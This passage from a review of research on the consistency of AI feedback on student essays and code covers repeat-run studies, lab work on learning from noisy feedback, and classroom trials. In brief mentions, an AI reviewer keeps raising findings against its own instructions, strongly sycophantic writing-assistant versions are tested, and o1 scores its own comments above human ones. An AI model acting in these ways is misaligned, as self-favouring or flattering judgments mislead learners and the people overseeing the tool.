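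The check can be stricter for programs, because the tester can write a small test for each point of advice and run it on every later draft. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or below. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer changes it to reject negative numbers but forgets zero, so a test using −3 passes even though the function still accepts zero. A later edit to another function can also bring a fixed fault back.

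Alenezi simulated such histories for 441 review comments on small Python programs. A rule that counted a fault as fixed once the lines under the comment had changed was wrong in 73% of cases where the fault remained. A rule that stopped checking after the first passed test missed every fault that came back. Rerunning the tests whenever the relevant code changed reduced wrongly closed points to 11% and caught 80% of the returning faults. Because Alenezi constructed the histories, the figures don't measure how often students make such mistakes, but they show that a tool shouldn't close a point just because the student has edited that passage.

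The opposite problem is a tool that keeps finding more to criticize. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that produced 111 reports on 20 pieces of work in a software project. Only five reports contained no findings, although the reviewer's instructions described a clean report as the usual result. Six times, the reviewer raised findings serious enough to stop the work after an earlier report had raised none. The work had changed in between, so it is unclear how many of these faults the reviewer had missed earlier. Running the reviewer repeatedly on the unchanged versions would have helped to answer that.

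A tester should also submit work that trusted markers consider finished. If the judge still finds several faults in every run, a student who follows its advice will never finish revising.

### Essays

Wang and colleagues come closest to a repeat test of essay comments. Besides counting shared words, they used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. Comments generated at temperature 1 scored 0.67 against those generated at temperature 0. Changing the model version or simplifying the instructions gave scores of 0.70 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues call the comments fairly similar, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what comments on two unrelated essays would score. A single similarity score also cannot show whether the top priority changed or whether one comment contradicted the other.

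How a tool asks the model for comments affects how much advice it gives. GPT-4o raised an average of 2.1 problems per criterion when it answered all nine marking criteria in one reply, and 6.1 when each criterion had its own call. Longer lists can overlap more between runs. If the judge in the earlier example mentioned the nine lesser faults with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25, the share of points that recur would rise from 60% to 79%, but the student would have nine or ten points to read instead of five.

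The quality of comments also varies between runs. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) had GPT-5.1 write eight comments on each criterion for each essay at temperature 0.7. They trained small models to pick the best and worst of the eight, based on how specific, helpful and valid they were. Other small models, standing in for students, revised essays more successfully with the best comments than with the worst. A builder could use the same method to show students only the best comment. But if a student resubmitted the essay, the best of eight new comments might raise different points, so the builder would still need to measure how much the advice overlapped.

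Comparing comments on different students' work provides much weaker evidence. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), students who got the same number of points on a statistics exam question received feedback that differed in length, structure and content. But two students can lose the same number of points for different mistakes, and then they should get different advice.

Advice should also change from one draft to the next. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) compared a university writing teacher's comments on 834 paragraphs with those of six models. They sorted the comments into seven types and tested whether the share of each type changed significantly between the first draft, the revision and the final draft. In the teacher's comments, the shares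 of five types changed significantly at both steps. The best model, Mistral-24B, had three such types, and one model showed no significant change.

| Share of comments | Teacher: first draft | Revision | Final | Mistral-24B: first draft | Revision | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out mistakes | 11% | 24% | 3% | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| Asking for clarification | 8% | 13% | 3% | 47% | 30% | 42% |
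| Asking for more detail | 24% | 8% | 1% | 11% | 34% | 14% |
| Praise | 27% | 38% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting significant changes between drafts makes Mistral-24B look more like the teacher than it was, because the count doesn't include the direction of each change. The teacher pointed out more mistakes in the revision and very few in the final draft, while the model did the reverse. Requests for clarification followed the same pattern. By the final draft, 85% of the teacher's comments were praise, but the model never praised a paragraph, although its instructions included the draft stage and the earlier feedback. The results come from one teacher and from models released in 2025 or earlier, but people building feedback tools can easily make the same comparison by sorting a tool's comments by draft.

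### Code

In *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, comment three times on each of 55 Java programs from an introductory course. They found inconsistencies in 82% of the 165 comments. These were contradictions within a comment, such as advice to write `size` instead of `size`, or between a comment's advice and its own sample solution. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much repeated comments on the same program differed.

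Their results for each run give some evidence of how the feedback varies with repetition. On the harder of the two exercises, the model commented on 22 students' programs in each run. Every correction was false for 8 programs in the first run, 4 in the second and 11 in the third, so at least seven students would have received entirely false corrections in the third run but not in the second. The model also recognised only 16% of the correct programs as correct, so most students who had finished the exercise would have been told to fix something. Larger models do much better, and Azaiz and colleagues advise against using this one for beginners.

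Tal and colleagues ran a true repeat test with much stronger models. Findings recurred more often when they were also on the reference list produced by Snyk's conventional scanner. Of the 158 distinct findings on the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that were not on it, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one. Averaged over pairs of runs, a finding that was not on the list but appeared in one run had about a 54% chance of appearing in the other.

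Part of the gap may come from the matching rules. A finding matched the reference list if it named the right type of flaw, wherever it was, but two extra findings counted as the same only if they also gave the same file and line. A model that reported one flaw on line 40 and then on line 42 would look inconsistent. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells the scanner, though they acknowledge that some of the extra findings are real flaws.

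Consistency varied greatly between setups. Over the five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only five extra findings, all of which appeared at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, 37 of which appeared only once. Consistent results could still be incomplete. On the largest application, Opus 4.6 at high effort gave the same result every time but missed every flaw that would let an attacker read or delete files outside the permitted folder.

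In *SWR-Bench*, five runs of one model had only 27 correctly identified issues in common, though this count depends heavily on how many issues each run found. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash combine ten of its own reviews into one. This raised the share of known issues it found from 14% to 30%, but the share of its points that matched a known issue works out at about 17% before and after. For a learner, keeping the points that recur is usually better than keeping every point that any run raised.

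Some tools combine rule-based feedback with open-ended advice, and testers should measure the consistency of each separately. *Checkstyle+* (2025) describes a tool that checks Java code against a list of style rules. Its model kept adding unrequested recommendations, so the researchers ran it ten times on the same ten files and compared the outputs with and without these extras. If the rule-based part is stable, a builder can show it to every student and label the rest as optional.

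### Portfolios and design work

No published study appears to have submitted the same portfolio to a model several times and compared the advice. The nearest evidence concerns critiques of app and website designs. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), which used GPT-4 to check screenshots against ten general usability principles, notes that earlier studies of AI design feedback had ignored the randomness of the models. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025), a review of 38 studies, lists invented interface elements, flawed critiques and different results from identical prompts among the problems researchers reported. Neither paper estimates how much of the advice on a portfolio would recur.

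Portfolios are harder to test than essays because a short comment can't cover every piece. If each comment discusses three of ten pieces chosen at random, two comments will share only 0.9 pieces on average (3 × 3/10). The advice would look very different even if the judge's opinion of each piece never changed. A builder can avoid this by asking for a comment on every piece and comparing the comments piece by piece, then separately testing the overall advice, such as which piece to remove.

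### How much human markers' comments vary

Human markers don't give the same advice either. Murray (2018), in *An exploratory study into the consistency and effectiveness of written feedback*, had markers at a New Zealand university comment on the same assignments. The markers differed in the grades they gave, the amount and type of feedback, and the message of their comments. Few comments covered what students were aiming for, how they were doing and what to do next. The study had only a few markers at one university, so it can't serve as a benchmark for AI judges.

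The markers in the study by Wang and colleagues commented in quite different ways. One commented on only 24% of the criteria but raised an average of 3.8 problems per comment. Another commented on every criterion but raised an average of 1.3 problems per comment, and nearly half of those comments identified no problem. Multiplying these figures gives roughly similar numbers of problems per essay for the two markers, but a student of the first would have received no comments on most of the criteria.

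*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of comments from nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model. Students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and each of 90 answers received comments from three assistants and the model. Three researchers, who didn't know who had written each comment, scored it out of 10 on five criteria, such as whether it identified a fault and gave useful guidance. The model's comments scored at least 8 in 79% of cases, compared with 62% for the assistants' comments. The model averaged 8.5, while the assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and two assistants averaged higher than the model.

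One student's answer described a function line by line when it should have said that the function prints two numbers in order. Three of the four comments told the student to describe the code at a higher level. The fourth criticized only the word "input", so a student who followed it would have fixed a minor problem and still had the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues found that the quality of the model's comments varied less from student to student, but they collected only one comment from it on each answer, so they could not tell whether a second would have given the same advice. They also had o1 score all the comments, and it rated its own higher than the researchers did and the assistants' lower. A tester who uses a model to decide which points are valid should therefore check its decisions against a person's, especially when the same model wrote the comments.

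AI and human reviewers may also disagree because they look for different things. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers commented more often than people on testing and on how code handles unusual inputs. A point that no human marker raised may still be correct, so the tester should check it against the work before counting it as invented.

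## What unreliable feedback does to learning

A student who revises and resubmits an essay will usually judge the revision by the change in score. Part of that change is noise, so a better draft can get a lower score and lead the student to think the revision made the essay worse.

### When a better draft gets a lower score

Suppose a revision raises an essay's long-run average score by 40 points out of 1,000, and single scores vary around their average with a standard deviation (SD) of 43, the typical run-to-run figure in Sunkavalli's audit. The gap between the two drafts' scores then has an SD of √2 × 43, or about 61. The probability that the better draft scores higher is Φ(gain / (√2 × SD)), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. Here z is 0.658, which gives a probability of about 74%. About one time in four, the student's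 score falls even though the essay improved.

The table gives the chance of such a false drop for three sizes of real gain.

| Scoring | Gain of 20 | Gain of 40 | Gain of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, one run per draft | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| Same judge, average of three runs per draft | 29% | 13% | 1% |
| A different judge for each draft, one run | 44% | 39% | 28% |

When a different judge scores each draft, differences between judges raise the standard deviation of a score from 43 to 98. The better draft then scores higher only 61% of the time, and averaging three runs from each judge raises that by one percentage point.

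The formula assumes that the errors are bell-shaped, independent and equally large for both drafts, and that any bias the judge has about an essay applies equally to its revision. It also ignores ties, which occur in Sunkavalli's Portuguese scores because those scores move in steps of 40. The gain is measured on the judge's own scale, where compression can make it smaller than the gain a human marker would see.

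A student who keeps every change that raises the score and undoes every change that lowers it will therefore undo about a quarter of the 40-point improvements and keep about a quarter of the changes that make the work 40 points worse.

Luck can also make a useless change look good. Students have the most reason to revise after a disappointing score, and some disappointing scores are just bad luck. If a first score falls 43 points below the essay's average, the unchanged essay has an 84% chance of scoring higher next time. A student who had swapped a few short words for long ones before resubmitting would conclude that long words raise scores.

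A tool can prevent most false drops by reporting a change only when it is larger than random variation in the scores would usually produce, which means at least 69 points with three runs per draft. If a draft really improved by 40 points, the tool would then report a drop only about once in a thousand times. But it would report the gain only about 20% of the time, and otherwise it would have to tell the student that there was no clear difference.

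### Learning from feedback that is sometimes wrong

Psychologists have measured how much wrong feedback people can tolerate by controlling how often the feedback is wrong. In *What is in the feedback?*, Bakic, De Raedt and colleagues (2015) showed 45 students six pictures, one at a time, and had them work out by trial and error which of two keys went with each. The feedback was always valid for two pictures, valid 80% of the time for another two, and random for the rest. Accuracy rose fastest with fully valid feedback, more slowly at 80%, and not at all with random feedback.

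The students also rated, from 0 to 100, how certain they were of each pairing and how clear it was. Certainty averaged 83 for the fully valid pairs and 73 for the 80% pairs, but clarity fell further, from 72 to 47. When feedback was wrong one time in five, students mostly found the right key and felt fairly sure of it, but the connection still seemed unclear to them.

McColeman, Ancell and Blair (2011), in *A Tale of Two Processes*, compared more levels of feedback accuracy. They had 157 undergraduates sort pictures of imaginary microbes into four types. Two of the three visible features determined the type. After each answer, a "professor" gave an opinion that was correct 100%, 87.5%, 75% or 62.5% of the time, depending on the group. The students knew the professor could be wrong. Over 360 trials, the 87.5% group caught up with the group that got perfect feedback. The 75% group stayed behind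 both, and the 62.5% group did worst.

These levels are close to the chances that a 40-point gain shows up as a gain: 87% with three averaged runs, 74% with one run and 61% with a change of judge. The comparison suggests that the two extra runs per draft are worthwhile, though a student watching a score has a harder job than McColeman's participants did. With four possible answers, a professor who is right 75% of the time names the correct type nine times as often as any particular wrong one. A score that moves in the right direction 74% of the time is right only about three times as often as it is wrong.

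*Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (Wang, Christie and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 107 students guessed which of two computer players had won a round. Before each guess, a student could look inside one of three boxes. One box predicted the winner 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of the time, depending on the student's group, and the other two were useless. Students in the 95% and 100% groups quickly learned to open the useful box, while those in the 75% and 85% groups improved little or not at all over 400 rounds.

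The tasks differ in what the learner has to discover. McColeman's participants could see all three features every time, while the students with the boxes had to work out where to look. Essay writers are somewhat like those students. They may change the introduction, add two sources and cut a paragraph between drafts, and they can't tell from a single score which change mattered. Changing one thing at a time would help, but each change would then be small, and noise hides small gains most often.

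### Why it matters which cases the judge gets wrong

Two sources of feedback can be wrong equally often but harm learning by very different amounts. Ashby and Vucovich (2016) showed this in *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning* by holding the error rate fixed. Their participants sorted 600 discs, with stripes that varied in width and angle, into categories A and B. They heard a high tone when they were right and a low tone when they were wrong. For some participants, the best strategy was a simple rule, with thin stripes in A and thick ones in B. For the others, it combined width and angle in a way that is almost impossible to put into words. In every condition, the best strategy was right 80% of the time.

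The conditions differed in which discs made up the other 20%. In the high-contingency condition, most of the exceptions lay near the boundary, such as discs with stripes of middling width. A participant who had found the rule would already be unsure about those discs and could expect some low tones. In the low-contingency condition, Ashby and Vucovich picked the exceptions at random, so a disc with very thin stripes was as likely to break the rule as a middling one. Even a participant who knew the rule could not tell when a low tone was coming. Feedback contingency is the degree to which learners can come to predict the feedback from what they did.

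The table counts the participants who learned well, which generally meant sorting at least 70% of the last 100 discs correctly.

| Experiment and task | High contingency | Low contingency |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, simple rule | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| First experiment, combined features | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Second experiment, simple rule | 22 of 25 | 5 of 30 |
| Second experiment, combined features | 8 of 22 | 1 of 24 |

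Average accuracy in the low-contingency conditions was about 57% or 58%, against 50% for guessing, and it did not improve with practice. In the first experiment, slight misperceptions of discs near the boundary could have given the high-contingency groups an advantage of up to about four percentage points. Ashby and Vucovich moved all the discs away from the boundary in a second experiment to rule out this explanation for the gap, and the gap remained. At the end of the second experiment, 24 of the 54 low-contingency participants appeared to be guessing, compared with 3 of the 47 in the high-contingency conditions.

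The result contradicts standard models of reinforcement learning, in which surprising feedback causes more learning. For the simple rule, Ashby and Vucovich suggest that participants who hear a low tone after a borderline disc blame their eyesight and keep the rule, while those who hear one after an obvious disc conclude that the rule is wrong and drop it, even if it was right. They did not test this explanation directly.

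Ordinary run-to-run noise somewhat resembles the high-contingency condition. It mostly distorts the scores of small improvements, and a student who knows that a revision was minor can learn not to expect much from the score. Mistakes on obvious cases are likely to do more harm. A student who deletes the evidence for a claim and sees no change in the score, or fixes a plain error and sees the score fall, has reason to doubt a correct rule. A builder choosing between two equally accurate judges should therefore have markers sort the anchor set into clear and borderline cases. The judge that makes fewer mistakes on the clear cases is probably better for learning.

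### Learners who stop using the feedback

Some people respond to unreliable feedback by ignoring it. *Feedback Discounting in Probabilistic Categorization* (Sewell, Warren and colleagues, 2018) studied this in 29 people who sorted four lines at different angles into two categories over 720 trials. One line belonged to category A 80% of the time, and the others 60%, 40% and 20%. The best strategy is to always choose the likelier category, which is right 70% of the time on average. Many people instead match the probabilities, for instance by answering A on about 80% of trials with the first line. Matching is right only 60% of the time on average.

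Sewell and colleagues fitted two versions of a learning model to each person's answers. In one, feedback had the same influence throughout. In the other, they multiplied its influence on trial *n* by 1 / (1 + ρ*n*), so feedback loses influence faster when ρ is larger. With ρ at 0.1, feedback has half its original influence by trial 10 and a tenth by trial 90. The second version fitted significantly better for 11 of the 29 people. A brain response that normally follows negative feedback almost disappeared in these 11, and their answers came closer to the best strategy than those of the other 18.

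Ignoring the feedback worked because the probabilities never changed and the 11 had already learned them. Ignoring feedback can backfire when there is something new to learn. In earlier experiments that Sewell and colleagues review, people made poor use of helpful information that appeared only partway through a task, partly because they were discounting feedback and partly because what they had already learned got in the way.

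For a student, the equivalent would be a new assignment with different criteria, or an improved version of a tool that used to be bad. Such a student may also be slow to engage again. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work, including an experiment whose participants learned nothing from inaccurate feedback and did not start learning right away when it became accurate.

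### When noisy feedback teaches more

Little and Lewandowsky (2009), in *Better Learning With More Error*, found that wrong feedback can improve one kind of learning. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, participants sorted objects with four features. Two features together determined the category, and the other two were irrelevant to it but tended to occur together. One group's feedback was always valid, and the other's was valid 75% of the time. Participants then filled in missing features on incomplete objects. The group with 75% valid feedback did better, while the group with perfect feedback scored near chance.

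Perfect feedback had led people to focus on the two features that decided the category, so they noticed little else. Wrong feedback kept them looking at other features too. McColeman and colleagues found the same pattern with an eye-tracker. The groups with imperfect feedback kept looking at the irrelevant feature more often than the group with perfect feedback, though for the 87.5% group the difference fell just short of significance.

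Despite this benefit, the 75% group made less use of the pair of features that determined the category. Whether noisy feedback is worthwhile for a writer depends on the criterion. Some noise might keep a student from fixating on something trivial that a judge rewards, such as length, and leave room for better ideas, but if the criterion is sound, noise mainly slows the student down.

There are also better ways to widen a student's attention than giving wrong feedback. McCune's *Why we need dialogue about what makes for good assessed work* recommends showing students varied examples of past work, which makes them less likely to copy one good essay as a formula.

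### How far the laboratory results apply to essays

Writing an essay is very different from sorting discs. Some of the differences make the laboratory results look too pessimistic, but the amount of feedback does not. Participants in these experiments got hundreds of rounds of feedback within an hour or two, while a student may get ten marks in a year, far too few for the errors to average out. Even after 600 discs, most of Ashby and Vucovich's low-contingency participants had learned nothing.

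The feedback errors in laboratory studies were also random, whereas some of an AI judge's errors, such as penalizing hedging, are much the same every time. A student can learn to predict these errors, but then learns the judge's mistakes along with its standards.

Students also need to be able to state what they have learned, because they have to apply it to the next essay without the AI judge. According to *Asking the right questions*, an article on category-learning research methods, inconsistent feedback discourages people from testing explicit hypotheses and leaves them less able to state the rule.

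Students who write essays, however, already know something about good writing and often get comments as well as a score. When a comment names the fault, they don't have to guess what it is, and they can check the comment against the essay. The studies that Li and colleagues review suggest that weaker students in particular learn more from an explanation than from a verdict alone.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when wrong marks come with useful explanations. Students in an introductory programming course described in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The course's automatic grader marked each answer right or wrong and then always showed model answers, so students could check any mark. The grader was a simple statistical model, not a language model, and about as accurate as the teaching assistants, at roughly 87%. The researchers added practice questions that were always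 marked right or always marked wrong, whatever the student wrote, and later gave each student slightly altered versions of the same questions. They analysed data from 29 students who were interviewed and 36 who did the exercises alone as an online survey.

| Practice answer | Mark | Later question right, interviews | Later question right, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37% | 32% |
| Wrong | Right | 28% | 10% |
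| Right | Right | 78% | 77% |
| Right | Wrong | 73% | 32% |

Marking wrong answers as right did the most consistent harm. Students could have found their mistakes by reading the model answers, but they recognised them in only 32% of these cases in the interviews and 4% in the survey. Many had skimmed or skipped the explanation, and some seemed reluctant to admit an error once the grader had marked the answer right. Stronger students caught these mistakes less often than weaker ones and were harmed more by them, possibly because they were more confident.

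Having a right answer marked wrong hurt only the survey students. Some of them reworded a good answer until it was too vague to count as correct. The interviewees had to explain their thinking aloud, which Li and colleagues suspect protected them. The survey figure of 32% is imprecise because it comes from just 19 answers.

Li and colleagues could not randomise who wrote a wrong answer, so they adjusted for students' grades, confidence and question difficulty, among other things. The study is still the best guide here to how the laboratory findings carry over, and it suggests that explanations protect students mainly when something makes students read and think about them.

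### Effort

Incorrect marks also change how much effort students put into the feedback. In the survey, the median student spent 14 seconds on the explanation when a correct answer was marked wrong, but only 7 seconds when a wrong answer was marked correct. Students therefore put in less effort when they have the most to learn. A tool could counter this by asking students to compare their answer with a model answer before it shows them the mark.

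Noisy scores can also reward students for resubmitting an essay instead of revising it. If students can submit as often as they like and keep the best score, the best of four unchanged submissions will be about 45 points above the essay's average score, and the best of five about 50 points above. Submitting a revision once would gain them less on average, even if the revision raised the essay's average score by 40 points. A tool that shows the average of all runs, or returns the stored score for an unchanged essay, removes this incentive, though a stored score also hides the noise from the student.

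### Trust and complaints about inconsistent marking

People don't judge the reliability of feedback very accurately. At the end of their experiment, McColeman and colleagues asked participants how often the professor had been right. The group with perfect feedback guessed 72% on average, while the groups whose feedback was right 87.5%, 75% and 62.5% of the time guessed 65%, 60% and 48%. Except in the 62.5% group, people who had done better rated the professor more highly, perhaps because success made them trust the feedback or because trust helped them succeed.

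Students in the programming course misjudged the grader in a more lopsided way, estimating on average that it marked about a third of right answers wrong but only about a tenth of wrong answers right. Earlier research on a similar grader, reviewed by Li and colleagues, found that students overestimated the first kind of error and that many didn't know the second kind happened at all. So students were suspicious of bad marks and accepted good ones, when the opposite would have helped them most. Lost trust also matters for skill, because students act on feedback only if they find its source credible.

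Students' complaints about human marking show how they experience inconsistency. McCune, who works on teaching at the University of Edinburgh, read students' comments in the National Student Survey of final-year students in the UK. Students in all three of the university's colleges complained of inconsistent marking, unclear feedback or not knowing how to succeed. Student Voice AI's *What do AI students need from marking criteria in the UK?* counts about 13,300 UK survey comments on marking criteria, 88% of them negative. The company sells analysis of student comments, and its count covers every complaint about criteria, including vague ones, so it is weak evidence of how common inconsistency is.

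In a 2024–25 student project, students at the London School of Economics (LSE) described how inconsistent feedback affected their writing. Work praised in one class could be criticized in another, and they found it hard to develop a coherent writing strategy. They also got comments such as "unclear argument" that didn't refer to a specific passage, and found comments on particular lines or paragraphs far more helpful. The conflicting advice may be right for each course, since historians and economists expect different kinds of evidence, but it will seem arbitrary to students if nobody explains the difference.

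In another LSE project, on fair marking, 10 of 16 students rated the fairness of marking at 2 or 3 out of 4, and many blamed different markers or differences in harshness. Students who got on badly with a lecturer tended to doubt that lecturer's marking more. The sample is too small to show how widespread these views are, and neither project measured whether students who distrusted the marking learned less.

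McCune traces part of the problem to words that teachers and students understand differently. She quotes a tutor who told a student to cut a discussion of poverty down to its most relevant aspect. The student, who was new to the subject, replied that she could not tell which parts were relevant. The comment would not have helped her any more if every marker had written it. McCune suggests that markers meet every year or two to mark a few of the same pieces without seeing one another's marks, then discuss the differences. When she last did this on a new programme, the markers were shocked at how much their marks differed.

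## What trials of AI feedback with students show

The laboratory studies and the programming experiment by Li and colleagues tested feedback that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Trials in schools and universities test AI feedback with whatever errors and inconsistencies it has.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University listed 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education in November 2026, up from 20 in March. Deming (2026) reviewed 75 studies in *The education of an AI skeptic* and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. The positive share was about the same among the 14 studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the mostly positive results. Both collections also include studies of chatbots that explain material or draft essays,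 so their totals are only a rough guide to the evidence on AI feedback on students' own work.

The trials measure whether feedback improves the next draft and whether the student later does better on new work without it. The results differ sharply between these two outcomes. A student who adds a source in response to a comment has improved the essay, but may leave sources out of the next one.

### Better drafts

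Meyer and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 459 German tenth-graders learning English. One group revised an essay with comments from GPT-3.5, and the other was only told to revise. Chen and colleagues report in their review of earlier trials that the comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The average student with comments would rank at about the 58th percentile of the students without them.

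*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests AI help against a stronger alternative, trained human markers working alone. In an economics course at the University of Michigan, 354 students each drafted and revised two essays. Eleven teaching assistants marked 1,366 essays using either a tool called FeedbackWriter or a version of it without AI. For each item in a detailed rubric, FeedbackWriter used GPT-4o to find the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay met the item and draft a comment, often a question that hinted at the gap. Assistants had the AI suggestions for one of the two essays, chosen at random.

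The average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision with the suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage of the suggestions at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items. They report a d of 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. That seems too high, because the final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points. On the ordinary definition, 5 points is a d of about 0.3, which would move the student to about the 62nd percentile.

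The comment boxes started empty, and the assistants chose which AI suggestions to insert, edit or ignore before students saw any feedback. The assistants had also taken a one-semester course in giving feedback, and Lu and colleagues had rewritten vague rubric items so that the model could apply them. The result supports AI as an aid to trained markers but is weak evidence about a chatbot that a student consults alone. The assistants wrote more with the suggestions (286 words per essay against 157), so some of the gain may come from longer feedback.

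A bigger concern is that Lu and colleagues scored the revisions with GPT-4o, using the same rubric and method that had produced the suggestions. If the model wrongly judged that an essay lacked something, and the student made a change after the assistant passed on that comment, the model would probably credit the change. A human expert judged 35 rubric items on each of 60 essays, and the model agreed with 84.6% of those judgments. This shows that the scorer was fairly accurate overall, but not whether its errors favoured students who had followed its advice.

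Students who get AI feedback directly seem to revise about as well as those who get a teacher's feedback. Meyer and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between the effects of GPT-4's and teachers' feedback on revisions or later writing, in a trial with 391 German students that Walker and colleagues include.

Even large changes in how flattering the feedback is may barely affect the next draft. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an AI writing assistant, from objective to strongly sycophantic. Drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale with every version, and the final drafts did not differ significantly in quality. Participants with the objective version added about 15 words on average, while the others added 7 to 9.

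### Hints and test cases in programming courses

Programming courses can offer feedback after every failed submission and check each new attempt automatically. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach in an online web development course. For each assignment, the software randomly gave a student one of three kinds of GPT-4o hint, or none, in addition to the usual error messages. The changes in the table are relative to students without hints.

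| Content of the hint | Time to solution | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three problems, with explanations and next steps | −11% | −16% |
| One problem, with an explanation and next steps | −19% | −9% |
| Up to three problems, with no guidance on fixing them | −18% | −18% |

The researchers designed the one-problem hint for beginners, but it cut the number of attempts by about 20% among students with more than three years' programming experience and by less than 5% among the rest. The analysis covers only the 3,153 cases in which a student solved the assignment within 30 minutes, so it can't show whether hints kept anyone from giving up.

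*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) presents ProgFeed, a dataset of 6,693 submissions from 215 students learning Python. After a failed submission, a student got a short hint from GPT-4o-mini, a test case meant to expose the error, or no AI feedback. Students who got hints had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving the problem. If 80% of students without AI feedback succeeded, for example, their odds would be 4 to 1, and 2.33 times those odds would correspond to a success rate of about 90%, not twice the original rate. Students with hints were also about 9% more likely to succeed at any given attempt.

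Test cases brought no reliable benefit overall, and many were wrong. A test case gives an input and the output that a correct program should produce. For example, if a student's function for the average mark divides by one too few, the marks 2, 4 and 6 give 6 instead of 4. A valid test case would give 4 as the expected output. If the model gives 5, a correct program would fail the test too. Heickal and Lan found that 66% of the test cases were valid, 24% also failed the correct solution and 10% exposed no error. Submissions that got valid test cases had higher pass rates, but those students needed as many further submissions. Where a course has a correct solution, a developer can catch nearly all the bad cases by running each test on that solution and the student's program before showing it.

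Heickal and Lan assigned the three conditions at random, but because only failed submissions triggered feedback, they describe their results as associations, not effects. The next submission improved about a third of the time in each condition, with no significant difference between them.

Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, studied a similar hint system over three periods, in which it ran on o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5. In the first period, when the software assigned hints at random, a hint about one problem was associated with 29% higher odds that the next submission would be correct, and a diagnostic hint (a list of problems with little guidance) with 52% higher odds. Only the one-problem hint had a clear advantage in the second period, and only the diagnostic hint did in the third. In the later periods, students chose whether to receive hints and the model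 also changed, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the two changes. Even in the first period, some of the comparison submissions came from times when no AI feedback was available.

Each additional 205 characters in a hint, roughly two sentences, was associated with about half the odds of a correct next submission. This may be because the model writes longer hints for programs with more problems, so shortening the hints might not help.

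### New work without the feedback

Several randomized trials gave students AI feedback and then tested them without it. Besides the trial by Meyer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues review work by Kinder and colleagues (2025), Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) and Zhou and colleagues (2025). The table lists these alongside the 2026 trials.

| Trial | Students | AI feedback compared with | Later work without it |
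|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues (2024) | 459 school students | No feedback | New essay: d = 0.13, not significant |
| Kinder and colleagues (2025) | 269 trainee teachers | One expert text, the same for everyone | New case: slightly better reasons, but no more correct decisions |
| Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) | 248 programming students | Error messages and test results | Test: no significant difference in scores, but 27 minutes instead of 33 |
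| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | 257 programming students | Error messages | Second half of each module: almost all benefits gone |
| Meyer and colleagues (2026) | 391 school students | Teachers' feedback | Later writing: no significant difference |
| Lu and colleagues (2026) | 354 economics students | Assistants without AI | Quiz: no significant difference |

Walker and colleagues list a similar result in mathematics. Early access to LLM-Tutor, which comments on students' proofs, improved the homework of 155 university students but had no significant effect on their unassisted exam scores.

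Some of these trials were too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. With 459 students in two equal groups, a true effect of 0.13 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the first trial in the table whether the comments taught students anything.

The economics trial is more informative. Students could take a quiz on the same material the day after the revision was due. The average was 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without, but that gap arose because a larger share of the scores without AI came from the second quiz, which was much harder. After adjustment, scores were 0.7 points lower with AI, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). The adjustment also held the quality of the final draft constant, which could hide learning that came from writing a better revision. Any such learning was tiny, because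 a revision 5 points better went with a quiz score only about half a point higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising gave students just one chance to practise each idea.

*Can AI match human educators*, a summary from the labour economics institute IZA, describes a trial by Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov in which undergraduates got feedback from instructors, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4. Neither the students nor the instructors knew which source each student's feedback came from. The researchers judged the feedback by the students' next assignment and found ChatGPT 4's comparable to the instructors'. The summary also lists inconsistent grading among the models' shortcomings.

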